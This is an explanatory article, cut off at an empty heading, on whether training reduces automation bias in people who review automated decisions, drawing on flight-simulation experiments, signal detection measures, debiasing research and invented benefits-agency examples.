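# Does training reduce automation bias in people who review automated decisions?

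## What automation bias is and what training is supposed to change

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output, or miss problems it doesn't flag, because they don't check other available information. It matters wherever a person must review an automated decision before it takes effect. At a benefits agency, for example, software flags claims for suspected fraud, and a caseworker must approve each flag before a payment stops. At a hospital, detection software analyses X-rays, and a radiologist signs the result. Both are reviewers, people who must accept, change or reject the system's output. Their employer typically gives them some training and then assumes that they will catch the system's errors. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether training makes reviewers more likely to catch those errors, first in aviation and later in medicine and office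 work.

A checklist on human intervention from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), lists training, organisational practices and technical safeguards as things that human oversight needs. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, looked at incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence, and concluded that leaders can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes. An earlier review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), was less optimistic. It concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as novices. The year before its checklist, the EDPS also cautioned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply adding a human does not inherently lead to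 better outcomes.

Part of this disagreement arises because "training" covers several quite different activities, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the others. To see what each could change, we first need to understand what goes wrong when people review automated decisions.

### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

The classic definition of automation bias comes from research on airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Reviewers use the system's output as a mental shortcut (a heuristic) instead of examining the information themselves.

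Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when a caseworker stops a payment because the software flagged undeclared income, although payslips in the same file account for all of it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour because the computer did not mark it on the scan.

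A reviewer is complacent if they check an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, whether or not an error results. For example, a recruiter who uses a program to rank job applicants may not have opened a low-ranked application for months. If the program makes mistakes at any appreciable rate, the recruiter is complacent, even if the program happens to have ranked every applicant correctly in that time. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both.

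Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that it is too simple to explain every omission error by complacency and prescribe training as the cure. They had studied breast screening, in which specialists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Software marked areas that might be cancerous. It helped some readers on some cases and led others into errors on other cases, and both effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

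One mechanism they propose is that readers may start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose scan the software has not marked. The software's marks lead readers to recall more women, some of them needlessly, and a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. A reader who has made this shift examines the whole image and sees the suspicious spot, but does not recall the woman, even though she would have done so without the software. Telling this reader to be less complacent would not address the problem, because she is not being careless.

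Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a person shows automation bias only if they could have consulted evidence against the system's output. A caseworker who receives a fraud score and no file has nothing to check the score against, so following it is not a sign of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Training caseworkers therefore will not solve the problem when an agency withholds the file or allows ten seconds per case.

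Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that can occur when contrary evidence is available. In weak automation bias, the person never consults that evidence. In strong automation bias, the person is aware of it but follows the system anyway. Requiring caseworkers to open the payslips might help one who hadn't opened them, but one who read them and decided that the computer probably knew better has already followed the rule.

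### The simulated flight study

The journal article *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known demonstration of automation bias, an experiment with 80 students. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in more detail. Its design removes most of the excuses a reviewer might have.

Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. The most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up. Meanwhile, the student had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge pointer entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over the eight flights.

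Half of the students did all this unaided. The other half had a decision aid, a message panel that announced events and recommended the response. The panel stayed blank for six events, and for six more it displayed a wrong directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students beforehand that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that every other instrument was always accurate. The correct answer was on the same screen as the aid.

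The figures below are average numbers of events that the students handled correctly, calculated from the results in Skitka's NASA report.

| Events | Unaided students | Aided students |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked properly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The unaided students responded to the six unannounced events 97% of the time. Skitka reports 65% for the aided students in her discussion, but her results section gives an average of 2.44 misses out of six, which makes 59%, and the totals add up only with the lower figure. The gap between the groups is very large either way. Any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing one of these six events. This lenient scoring may be why the unaided students did so much better on them than on the 88 ordinary events,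 where they scored about 82%.

The wrong directives led to even more errors. Aided students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The unaided students had no directives to follow, so their 6.0 in the table is their total minus the other two rows.

Accuracy over all 100 events was still higher with the aid, at about 89% compared with 84% without it. Students with the aid got roughly eleven more of the ordinary events right and roughly six fewer of the twelve where it failed. A student who ignored the panel would have avoided both commission and omission errors but would probably have scored about five points lower overall. Training can therefore reduce both kinds of error and still leave an organisation worse off, although ignoring the aid would be better if it failed often enough. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the opposite tendency, algorithm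 aversion, in which people who have seen a system err may discount its advice even where it outperforms them.

On average, the students obeyed about two in three of the aid's wrong directives, even though they underestimated its reliability. When asked afterwards, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives had been right. The true figure was 94% in both cases.

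Other attitudes correlated more strongly with errors. The more strongly students agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility, the more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) and commission errors (0.66) they made. Students who thought the aid had issued more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Awareness of the aid's faults may have protected them, but Skitka collected these estimates after the flights. The awareness may instead have come from checking the gauges, since students who checked would have caught more wrong directives and so remembered more of them.

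Professional pilots behave similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. While preparing, they had been reminded of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Since they already knew the correct procedure, telling people the procedure may not be enough to prevent this error.

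### Five kinds of training

When Aviation Today asked Skitka what could be done, she said there were no quick and easy answers and suggested pointing out potential errors during training as the most immediate step. Five interpretations of that advice recur in research and policy, each based on a different guess about why reviewers fail.

The simplest form of training is a warning about the bias itself. The instructor explains that people tend to over-rely on automated advice, may describe commission and omission errors, and asks trainees to guard against them. The warning is meant to change what reviewers believe about their own judgement. It can work only if reviewers err partly because they do not know they are prone to err, and if knowing this leads them to act differently. Skitka tested such a warning in a second experiment for the same NASA report.

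Describing the system's errors is also meant to change what reviewers believe, in this case about the machine. How specific the description is matters a good deal. The flight students heard that the aid was imperfect, which gave them no reason to check one message more closely than another. A caseworker who learns that the fraud software often misreads the income of seasonal workers knows which files to check. The aim is for reviewers to spend their limited time where errors are likely and have good reason to accept the other decisions.

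In practice with failures, trainees work on realistic cases in which the system is sometimes wrong, and find out afterwards what they missed. Someone who has approved a clearly wrong recommendation in training may check the next one before approving it, without having to recall a lecture. Practice also changes beliefs, because trainees see for themselves how the system fails, but its distinctive aim is a habit of checking that lasts when they are busy. The engine-fire trial suggests why such a habit might be useful, since the pilots' knowledge helped them so little in the moment.

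Accountability instructions are meant to motivate reviewers to check. The organisation tells reviewers that someone will examine their decisions and that they must be able to justify them. This makes sense if reviewers know how to check and have the time, but see little reason to make the effort. The correlation between off-loaded responsibility and error in the flight study fits that account, but a correlation in one group of about 40 students cannot establish it. It also doesn't show that an instruction from a manager would make reviewers feel more responsible.

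The last kind of training improves people's ability to check the system's output. A radiologist practises reading scans without the computer's marks, a caseworker learns how to reconcile a payslip with a tax record, and an office worker learns to trace a claim in an AI-written summary back to its source. People who lack such skills gain little from being alert or well motivated, because they still cannot tell whether the system was right.

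On this last point, the flight study is a poor guide to most workplaces. Its students already had the ability they needed, as the unaided group's 97% response rate shows, and the gauges were infallible by design. These conditions make the experiment a clean demonstration of bias. A recruiter deciding whether a program was right to reject an applicant has a CV and perhaps a cover letter, but no infallible source to check the decision against. She may check carefully and still get it wrong, and she is unlikely to find out if she never interviews the applicant.

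## How to tell better error detection from general distrust

If reviewers accept fewer wrong recommendations after training, they may have become better at spotting errors or simply more suspicious. The fall does not show that training worked, because a reviewer can avoid all of a system's errors by rejecting everything it produces. Training can make people more suspicious in general. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment by Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024) in which a course on judging health news made US adults more sceptical of accurate cancer reports as well as inaccurate ones.

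To separate better detection from distrust, researchers have to count four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Error caught | Over-reliance |
| Output is correct | Under-reliance | Correct decision stands |

Silence counts as an output here, so omission errors belong in the same cell as commission errors.

Many experiments fill in only part of this table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance separately, but only eight measured under-reliance separately.

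### Sensitivity and response threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to monitoring and warns that human overseers can introduce errors of their own.

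The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some errors look ordinary and some correct decisions look odd. The reviewer rejects any output that looks more suspicious than a certain level, which she may have set without knowing it. That level is her response threshold, c. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart wrong and correct outputs look to her.

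Researchers can calculate a reviewer's ability to detect errors and her general distrust from two proportions. H is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

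A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she rejects 5% of them or 95%. A high c means she is reluctant to reject anything. Training that teaches her to recognise errors should raise d′, whereas training that only makes her more distrustful lowers c and leaves d′ roughly unchanged.

The formulas fail when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds a half to the number of rejections and one to the number of cases. Someone who catches five errors out of five then scores 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

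### An invented queue of 1,000 decisions

In a hypothetical example, software decides whether each of 1,000 benefit claims qualifies and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker reviews every decision. Rejecting a decision reverses it, so she fixes an error if the software was wrong and creates one if it was right.

Before training, the reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors and overturns 38 of the 950 correct decisions. Suppose she then takes either a scepticism course, which urges her to question the software more, or an income course, which teaches her to recognise claims on which the software has misread seasonal earnings.

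| | Before training | After the scepticism course | After the income course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught, of 50 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Correct decisions overturned, of 950 | 38 | 95 | 19 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.50 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| Response threshold (c) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Errors left at the end | 68 | 120 | 44 |

Both courses cut the number of wrong decisions she accepts from 30 to 25, so a study that measured only over-reliance would find them equally effective. But the agency's total errors rise from 68 to 120 after the scepticism course and fall to 44 after the income course. The software alone would make 50 errors, so her review improves on it only after the income course.

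The scepticism course led reviewers to catch five more errors but also to overturn 57 more correct decisions. That would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than eleven times as much harm as overturning a correct decision. This might be true in cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal and a needless recall usually is not. A lower threshold for overturning decisions can therefore be a sensible aim, but an organisation should not mistake it for better detection.

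Peh and colleagues give the formula for the best threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common errors are. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this caseworker should reject a decision only when it looks at least 19 times more typical of wrong decisions than of correct ones, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. With her original d′ of 1.50, she would then intervene about nine times in 1,000 cases, catching about six errors and overturning about three correct decisions. That would leave 47 or 48 wrong decisions, including the ones she introduced, compared with 50 if there were no reviewer. She can't do better than this without becoming more discerning.

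### What a fair test of training needs

A fair test of training compares trained reviewers with an untrained control group and shows both groups correct and wrong outputs. It also measures how well people do without the system, uses a realistic error rate, and tests reviewers again after a delay.

Reviewers should be randomly assigned to the training or to a control group that takes the same tests at the same times. Reviewers get used to a system as they work with it, and they may learn from the errors they see in the first test. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix these effects with those of the training.

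Each participant should see both correct and wrong outputs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one experiment that did this. It used a difficult quiz that mixed invented answers with a chatbot's correct ones, so the researchers could report both sensitivity and threshold. Some experiments instead give wrong advice to one group and correct advice to another. If both groups include trained and untrained people, researchers can still compare average rejection rates, but they cannot calculate d′ for any individual. Participants who see only bad advice may also soon learn to ignore it, which takes much less skill than finding one bad recommendation among twenty.

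Training that shows only fakes or errors may teach general distrust. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) discusses an earlier course on spotting AI-generated images. After the course, participants judged more of both the real and the AI-generated images to be synthetic, probably because it had shown them no real ones.

An unaided baseline shows how well people do the task without the system. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, including one in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. On their own they were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the software was right 87% of the time. Persuading these people to reject more of its advice would probably have made their decisions worse. A baseline also helps show whether a course made people better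 at checking automated decisions or better at the task itself.

Most studies obtain the baseline by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. It also differs from real casework, where a caseworker usually sees the software's flag before she opens the file. Measuring unaided performance on a separate set of cases avoids both problems.

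The proportion of wrong decisions in a test can reverse the result. Suppose a laboratory tested the invented caseworker on 1,000 claims, half of them wrongly decided, and she caught wrong decisions and overturned correct ones at the same rates as in the earlier example. The scepticism course would then reduce her final errors from 320 to 300 and look like a modest success. At the agency, where 5% of decisions are wrong, the course raises her errors per 1,000 claims from 68 to 120. A high error rate in the test may also encourage people to reject more decisions than they would at work.

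At a realistic error rate of 5%, though, researchers need 1,000 decisions to observe how a reviewer handles 50 errors, and even 50 are too few to judge one person. The caseworker's fall in d′ from 1.50 to 1.28 is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The rise in correct decisions overturned, from 38 to 95, is much too large to be chance. Her results would support the conclusion that she rejects more decisions, both wrong and correct, with no sign that she tells them apart any better. To detect changes in d′, a study at realistic error rates has to combine results from many reviewers.

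Finally, participants should take a second test, on new cases, weeks or months later. Immediately after a course, people remember the lesson and may guess that the test is about it, but an employer needs to know how they review decisions in ordinary work months later. Raees and Papangelis found that most research measures reliance in one-off interactions and that little of it examines how reliance changes over time.

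### Why trust and knowledge scores are poor substitutes

Asking people how far they trust a system takes much less work than scoring their decisions on hundreds of cases, but it measures their attitude rather than how much they rely on the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. The students in the flight study relied too much on an aid even though they underrated it.

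Experiments that measured both trust and behaviour find only a loose connection between them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who trusted an AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice about which ingredient was the source of carbohydrate, but trust had no significant relationship with reliance in their overall decision. A trust questionnaire can also miss a real change in behaviour. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled two experiments with 3,208 people, in which warnings roughly halved the effect of an AI's political arguments on participants' views. Their trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could have been chance.

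Confidence is a weak measure of improvement for a similar reason. A reviewer may finish a course surer of her judgement because she has improved or because she received a certificate, and the only way to tell which is to examine her decisions.

Self-rated knowledge is an even less direct measure of error detection. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. Even a knowledge test doesn't directly measure error detection, because someone who knows that chatbots invent facts may still miss an invented fact under time pressure. A knowledge test would have had the same limitation for the pilots in the engine-fire trial.

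This affects how organisations check their own training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts a checklist, on which an auditor confirms that someone has told the reviewer about over-trust, with a trial of whether reviewers detect wrong outputs. The trial needs far more time and expertise, but an auditor can complete the checklist whatever the reviewers' d′, their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

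### Current proposals for measuring over-reliance

A reviewer who accepts a system's output might have reached the same answer without it, so counting accepted and rejected outputs doesn't reliably show how much she relied on the system. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, and focus on cases where the two differ. They measure how often someone who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer (relative AI reliance) and how often someone who was right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong (relative self-reliance).

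Berger and colleagues' results, from more than 41,000 decisions, show why both numbers matter. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Those averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4, so people were mostly stubborn rather than good at detecting errors. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, their stubbornness hurt their accuracy. (Berger and colleagues define c the other way round, so a positive value means a tendency to reject.)

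*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts such losses on a single scale. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the best choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. It then calculates how well the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to side with the AI as often as the person did. The drop in the ideal score under that restriction is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. Any remaining gap between the restricted score and the person's actual score is the loss from trusting the AI on the wrong cases. Unlike d′, these measures account for how much each mistake matters, but researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone and to model what an ideal decision-maker could infer.

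All of these methods treat an output as either right or wrong. But a chatbot's report may contain forty statements of which three are false, and the user may keep some paragraphs and rewrite others. For such work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much users change the AI's draft, recording whether they open the sources, and checking later whether they achieved what they wanted. They also propose controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers compare how often people rely on output with how often it is correct. The studies with planted errors seem the most useful for judging training, because heavy editing may show only that the user distrusted the draft, and she may have deleted true statements along with false ones.

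Peh and colleagues' scoring method addresses that problem. Candidates correct an AI's draft that contains both unsupported statements and true but surprising ones, and they pass only if they fix the unsupported statements and leave the true ones alone. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind, and they have so far tried the grading rules only on simulated candidates.

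## Warning reviewers about their own automation bias

Warning reviewers about automation bias takes only a few minutes, less time than any other remedy. The second experiment in Skitka's NASA report still seems to be the clearest direct test of such a warning.

### The three-way instruction experiment

The participants were 144 students in 48 solo crews and 48 two-person crews. They did the same simulated flying task as in Skitka's first experiment, but over four flights. The decision aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In a two-person crew, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the map and gauges while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

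Every student heard the same caution about the aid as in the first experiment. Skitka also told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another group that they must. A third group received the same order as the second, along with an explanation of automation bias. The explanation covered people's tendency to over-rely on decision aids, the difference between omission and commission errors, and ways to prevent both, such as watching the instruments even when the aid was silent. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

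| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who heard the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those told only that they could verify the directives. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second crew member had a significant effect on commission errors. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing Skitka tried changed them significantly.

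Skitka concluded that explaining the bias reduced commission errors and that ordering students to verify did not. Her figures support this less firmly than she suggests. She reports an F statistic of 12.80. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. But the averages and standard deviations in the same paragraph imply an F of about 3.8, if each group contained 32 crews. Chance alone would produce differences that large only about 3% of the time, so the instructions probably did matter, but it is less clear which part of them did.

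The explanation group made 1.25 fewer commission errors than the could-verify group, with a margin of error of about 0.8, so that advantage is fairly secure. Its advantage over the must-verify group was only 0.72, with a margin of about 1.0, so the explanation may have added nothing to the order to verify. The order may also have helped on its own, since the must-verify group made about 0.5 fewer errors than the could-verify group, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that from no effect. An instructor who copies this training should keep both the order and the explanation.

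The flights began straight after the instructions and a five-minute practice session, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Students who had just learned the names of two errors could also guess what the experimenters were looking for.

Skitka counted only omission and commission errors, so we don't know whether the warned students also ignored more of the aid's correct directives. They had little reason to, because they could quickly check a directive against a gauge that was always correct. A caseworker has no such gauge, so a warning might affect her much as the scepticism course did in the invented example.

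### The companion study with professional pilots

Skitka's collaborators at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion study with professional pilots in a flight simulation. All the pilots flew in two-person crews, with no solo pilots for comparison. The crews still showed automation bias despite changes to the display and explicit training to verify the automation's output. Performance on a control flight and the importance of the event best predicted how a crew performed. The researchers reported a benefit from explaining automation bias only for the students.

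A joint summary of the two studies says that the explanation reduced the students' omission errors. This is probably a mistake, because Skitka's report and the journal article on the student experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), both say that the explanation reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged.

The pilot crews also showed what the researchers call phantom memory. After a false engine-fire message, pilots remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on people monitoring themselves, because a pilot who remembers checking the other indicators will believe she heeded the warning about automation bias and has no reason to act differently next time.

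Professionals may also benefit less from an explanation than students do. The students were new to the task and had no routine to change, whereas airline pilots have spent years working with automation that is nearly always right. A short briefing may do little to change habits formed over that time. The study of pilots cannot test this idea directly, because its task and equipment also differed from those in the student experiment.

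### Why a warning might miss omission errors

If a reviewer has resolved to check whatever the aid recommends, a wrong directive reminds her to do it. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds her to check, so she has to keep looking for problems even when nothing on the screen suggests there is one.

In the flying task, monitoring the gauges took much more work than checking the aid's messages. A gauge that entered a red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. To be sure of seeing every such event, a student had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or about 50 times per flight. In the first experiment, the aid displayed about twelve messages per flight, so checking them all took roughly a quarter as many looks, each prompted by the aid.

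Throughout, the student also had to use a joystick to keep a moving target lined up. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency arises under these conditions, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A warning can make someone want to watch the gauges, but it doesn't free up any attention for watching them.

Lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation, however. The unaided students in the first experiment had the same joystick task and still responded to 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce to the aided students. People could do the monitoring, but they did less of it when an aid usually alerted them. In explaining the bias, Skitka asked students to keep monitoring as though the aid were absent, which means giving up much of its convenience.

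The same difficulty arises in an office. A caseworker can respond to a warning about commission errors by reading the payslips in each file the fraud software flags. To avoid omission errors as well, she would have to examine the claims it did not flag. There may be hundreds of these for every flagged one, and the agency probably bought the software so that staff would not have to read them.

It is also possible that the warning reduced omission errors and the experiment failed to detect it. Students made fewer omission errors than commission errors to begin with, which left less room for improvement. If the explanation had cut omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, the difference would have been about 0.6 of an error. An experiment of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting that. There are good reasons to expect warnings to work better on commission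 errors, but the evidence that they do is weak.

### Does "cannot be prevented" mean "cannot be reduced"?

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" could mean either that training never eliminates the bias or that training has no effect on it.

In the student experiment, training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Students who heard an explanation of the bias and an order to verify still followed 43% of the wrong directives, compared with the roughly 64% they would have followed without either. Conditions were very favorable for the warning, since the students had just heard it and the correct information was on the same screen.

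The evidence for professionals is more discouraging. The pilot crews showed the bias despite their training, and there is no reported benefit from it. This is a reason to doubt that the students' improvement would carry over to experienced staff. Warnings may still have some effect on experienced staff, since a study can easily miss a modest effect when it has no solo comparison group and its crews differ a good deal from one another.

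Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) cite Skitka's student experiment as evidence that teaching people about automation bias can reduce it. In *Check the box!*, which reviews possible remedies and then reports an experiment on hiring software, they write that students who learned about the bias did better than both the control group and students who were only prompted to verify. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review, reached the opposite conclusion about training in general.

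The more useful description depends on what an organisation expects from the warning. A five-minute explanation that prevents a third of commission errors would be well worth adding to other safeguards, provided that reviewers do not start rejecting correct output as well. It would be a poor basis for deciding that unreliable software is safe to use if that decision assumes reviewers will catch nearly every wrong recommendation, because warned reviewers still followed 43% of them.

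### What general debiasing training adds

Psychologists have had more success with training against other biases, at least when the training goes well beyond a warning. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared a 30-minute video with a 60-minute computer game in two experiments. The US intelligence community's research agency funded the work and chose six biases that affect analysts, but automation bias was not among them.

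The first experiment covered confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes), explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation, and the bias blind spot (believing that one is less biased than one's peers). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information), judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype, and assuming that other people think as one does.

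The video defined each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to counter it, such as considering alternative explanations. The game put players in situations that provoked the biases. After each level, it showed them how biased their choices had been and gave them more practice. A later test took place eight or twelve weeks after the training. City, University of London summarised the average reductions in bias as follows:

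| Training | Reduction immediately | Reduction at the later test |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 25% | 19% |

The video is closer than the game to a warning about automation bias, because it explained the biases and offered advice without feedback. Its effects were smaller than the game's but lasted for at least two months, which suggests that people can retain what an explanation teaches them. However, every participant either watched the video or played the game, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from having taken the test before.

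The game worked better than the video, but the comparison doesn't show which of their differences was responsible. Sellier and colleagues (2019) attribute the games' large effects to personalised feedback and practice. This is plausible, but the game was also twice as long as the video and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out.

Because of the bias blind spot, a reviewer may agree that people over-rely on computers and still assume that her colleagues are the ones who do it. A general warning about people does not challenge that assumption. Feedback on her own decisions, such as a list of the wrong recommendations she has just approved, is harder to dismiss.

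### The dispute over transfer to real decisions

Sceptics of debiasing training accept that people can learn to spot a bias in a test, but doubt that they will do so later, when nothing reminds them of the lesson. There is good reason for this doubt, because people with a relevant skill can fail to apply it to a different kind of problem. Morewedge and colleagues mention weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions. Philosophers with training in logic reverse their preferences between similar moral dilemmas just as other academics do.

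Sellier and colleagues tested whether training carries over to a new setting. Business students played a game about confirmation bias either before or after working on a course case, and nobody told them that the two were related. In the case, they had to decide whether a team should enter a race, and the full evidence favoured staying out. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race. The effect was as strong for those who had trained at least 43 days earlier as for those who had trained about 11 days earlier.

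The trained students gave fewer written arguments in favour of racing, which fits the idea that the training changed how they thought. They were also less confident in their decisions than the untrained students, although they chose better. Students signed up for training sessions themselves, so the keener ones might have trained earlier, but the result held when the researchers compared only students who trained within a day of the case.

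The students applied the lesson without a reminder, which is evidence against the strongest sceptical position. But this is one experiment with one case, and PsyPost noted that researchers need to repeat it in other fields. The decision was also a course exercise, with no actual race or money at stake.

PsyPost's article adds that the result eases the worry about overcorrection, because trained students chose the best solution more often. But the students were tested on a single case in which doubting the obvious answer led to the right decision, so students who had become more doubtful in general would also have scored well. A fair test would include a second case in which the obvious answer was correct.

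Even if the effect is solid, it may apply only partly to automation bias. A reviewer who has read the software's recommendation and is looking for reasons to agree with it is showing something very like confirmation bias, and asking what would make the recommendation wrong could help her. Asking that question would do little to help a radiologist who never looks at the unmarked corner of a scan, because she has no hypothesis about it to question.

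### Warnings to people who review AI output

Recent work on AI offers little direct evidence on whether warning reviewers about their own automation bias helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system, and addressing the mental shortcuts behind automation bias, only as "potential mitigations". The 2026 experiments on AI political persuasion tested warnings, but their participants were forming opinions, whereas reviewers have to tell correct output from wrong output. In their hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told participants about the software's possible errors rather than about their own bias.

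The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a favourable attitude to AI, or if correcting them took extra effort. This suggests that a warning might temper an over-favourable attitude but would not reduce the effort. An employer could reduce it by making corrections as quick to enter as approvals.

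A warning that does change reviewers' attitudes may overcorrect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, cautions that measures against automation bias could lead reviewers to systematically discount AI output, which is also a bias. It argues that this may be the lesser evil, because human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that AI systems pose. That argument is weaker at a benefits agency, where wrongly reversing an approval can leave someone without money for rent.

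## Telling reviewers how often and why the system errs

An organisation can tell reviewers about the software's mistakes instead of warning them about their own bias. A caseworker at the benefits agency might receive any of four messages, and what she can do with the information varies a good deal from one to another.

| Message | Example |
|---|---|
| General notice | "The software can make mistakes." |
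| Overall error rate | "5% of its decisions are wrong." |
| Conditions | "It is often wrong about seasonal workers." |
| Reason | "It multiplies one month's earnings by twelve." |

Suppose that in the invented queue of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, 100 of the claims come from seasonal workers. The software gets 32 of these wrong, along with 18 of the other 900. The caseworker has time to reconstruct the claimant's income in 100 files, which always reveals any error. If she knows only that the software can err, or that it errs 5% of the time, she might pick the files at random and would then find five errors on average. If she knows that the software errs more often on seasonal workers' claims, she can check those 100 files and find 32 errors.

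A reviewer who knows why the software errs may also predict errors nobody told her about. If she knows that it multiplies one month's earnings by twelve, she can work out that it will misjudge a student with a summer job or an employee who has just received a bonus.

If a reviewer is told the conditions under which the system tends to err and concludes that the other 900 decisions are safe, she will miss the 18 errors among them. A general notice doesn't help her choose between files, but it might still be useful if her problem is that she has stopped opening them.

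### The tissue-sample experiments

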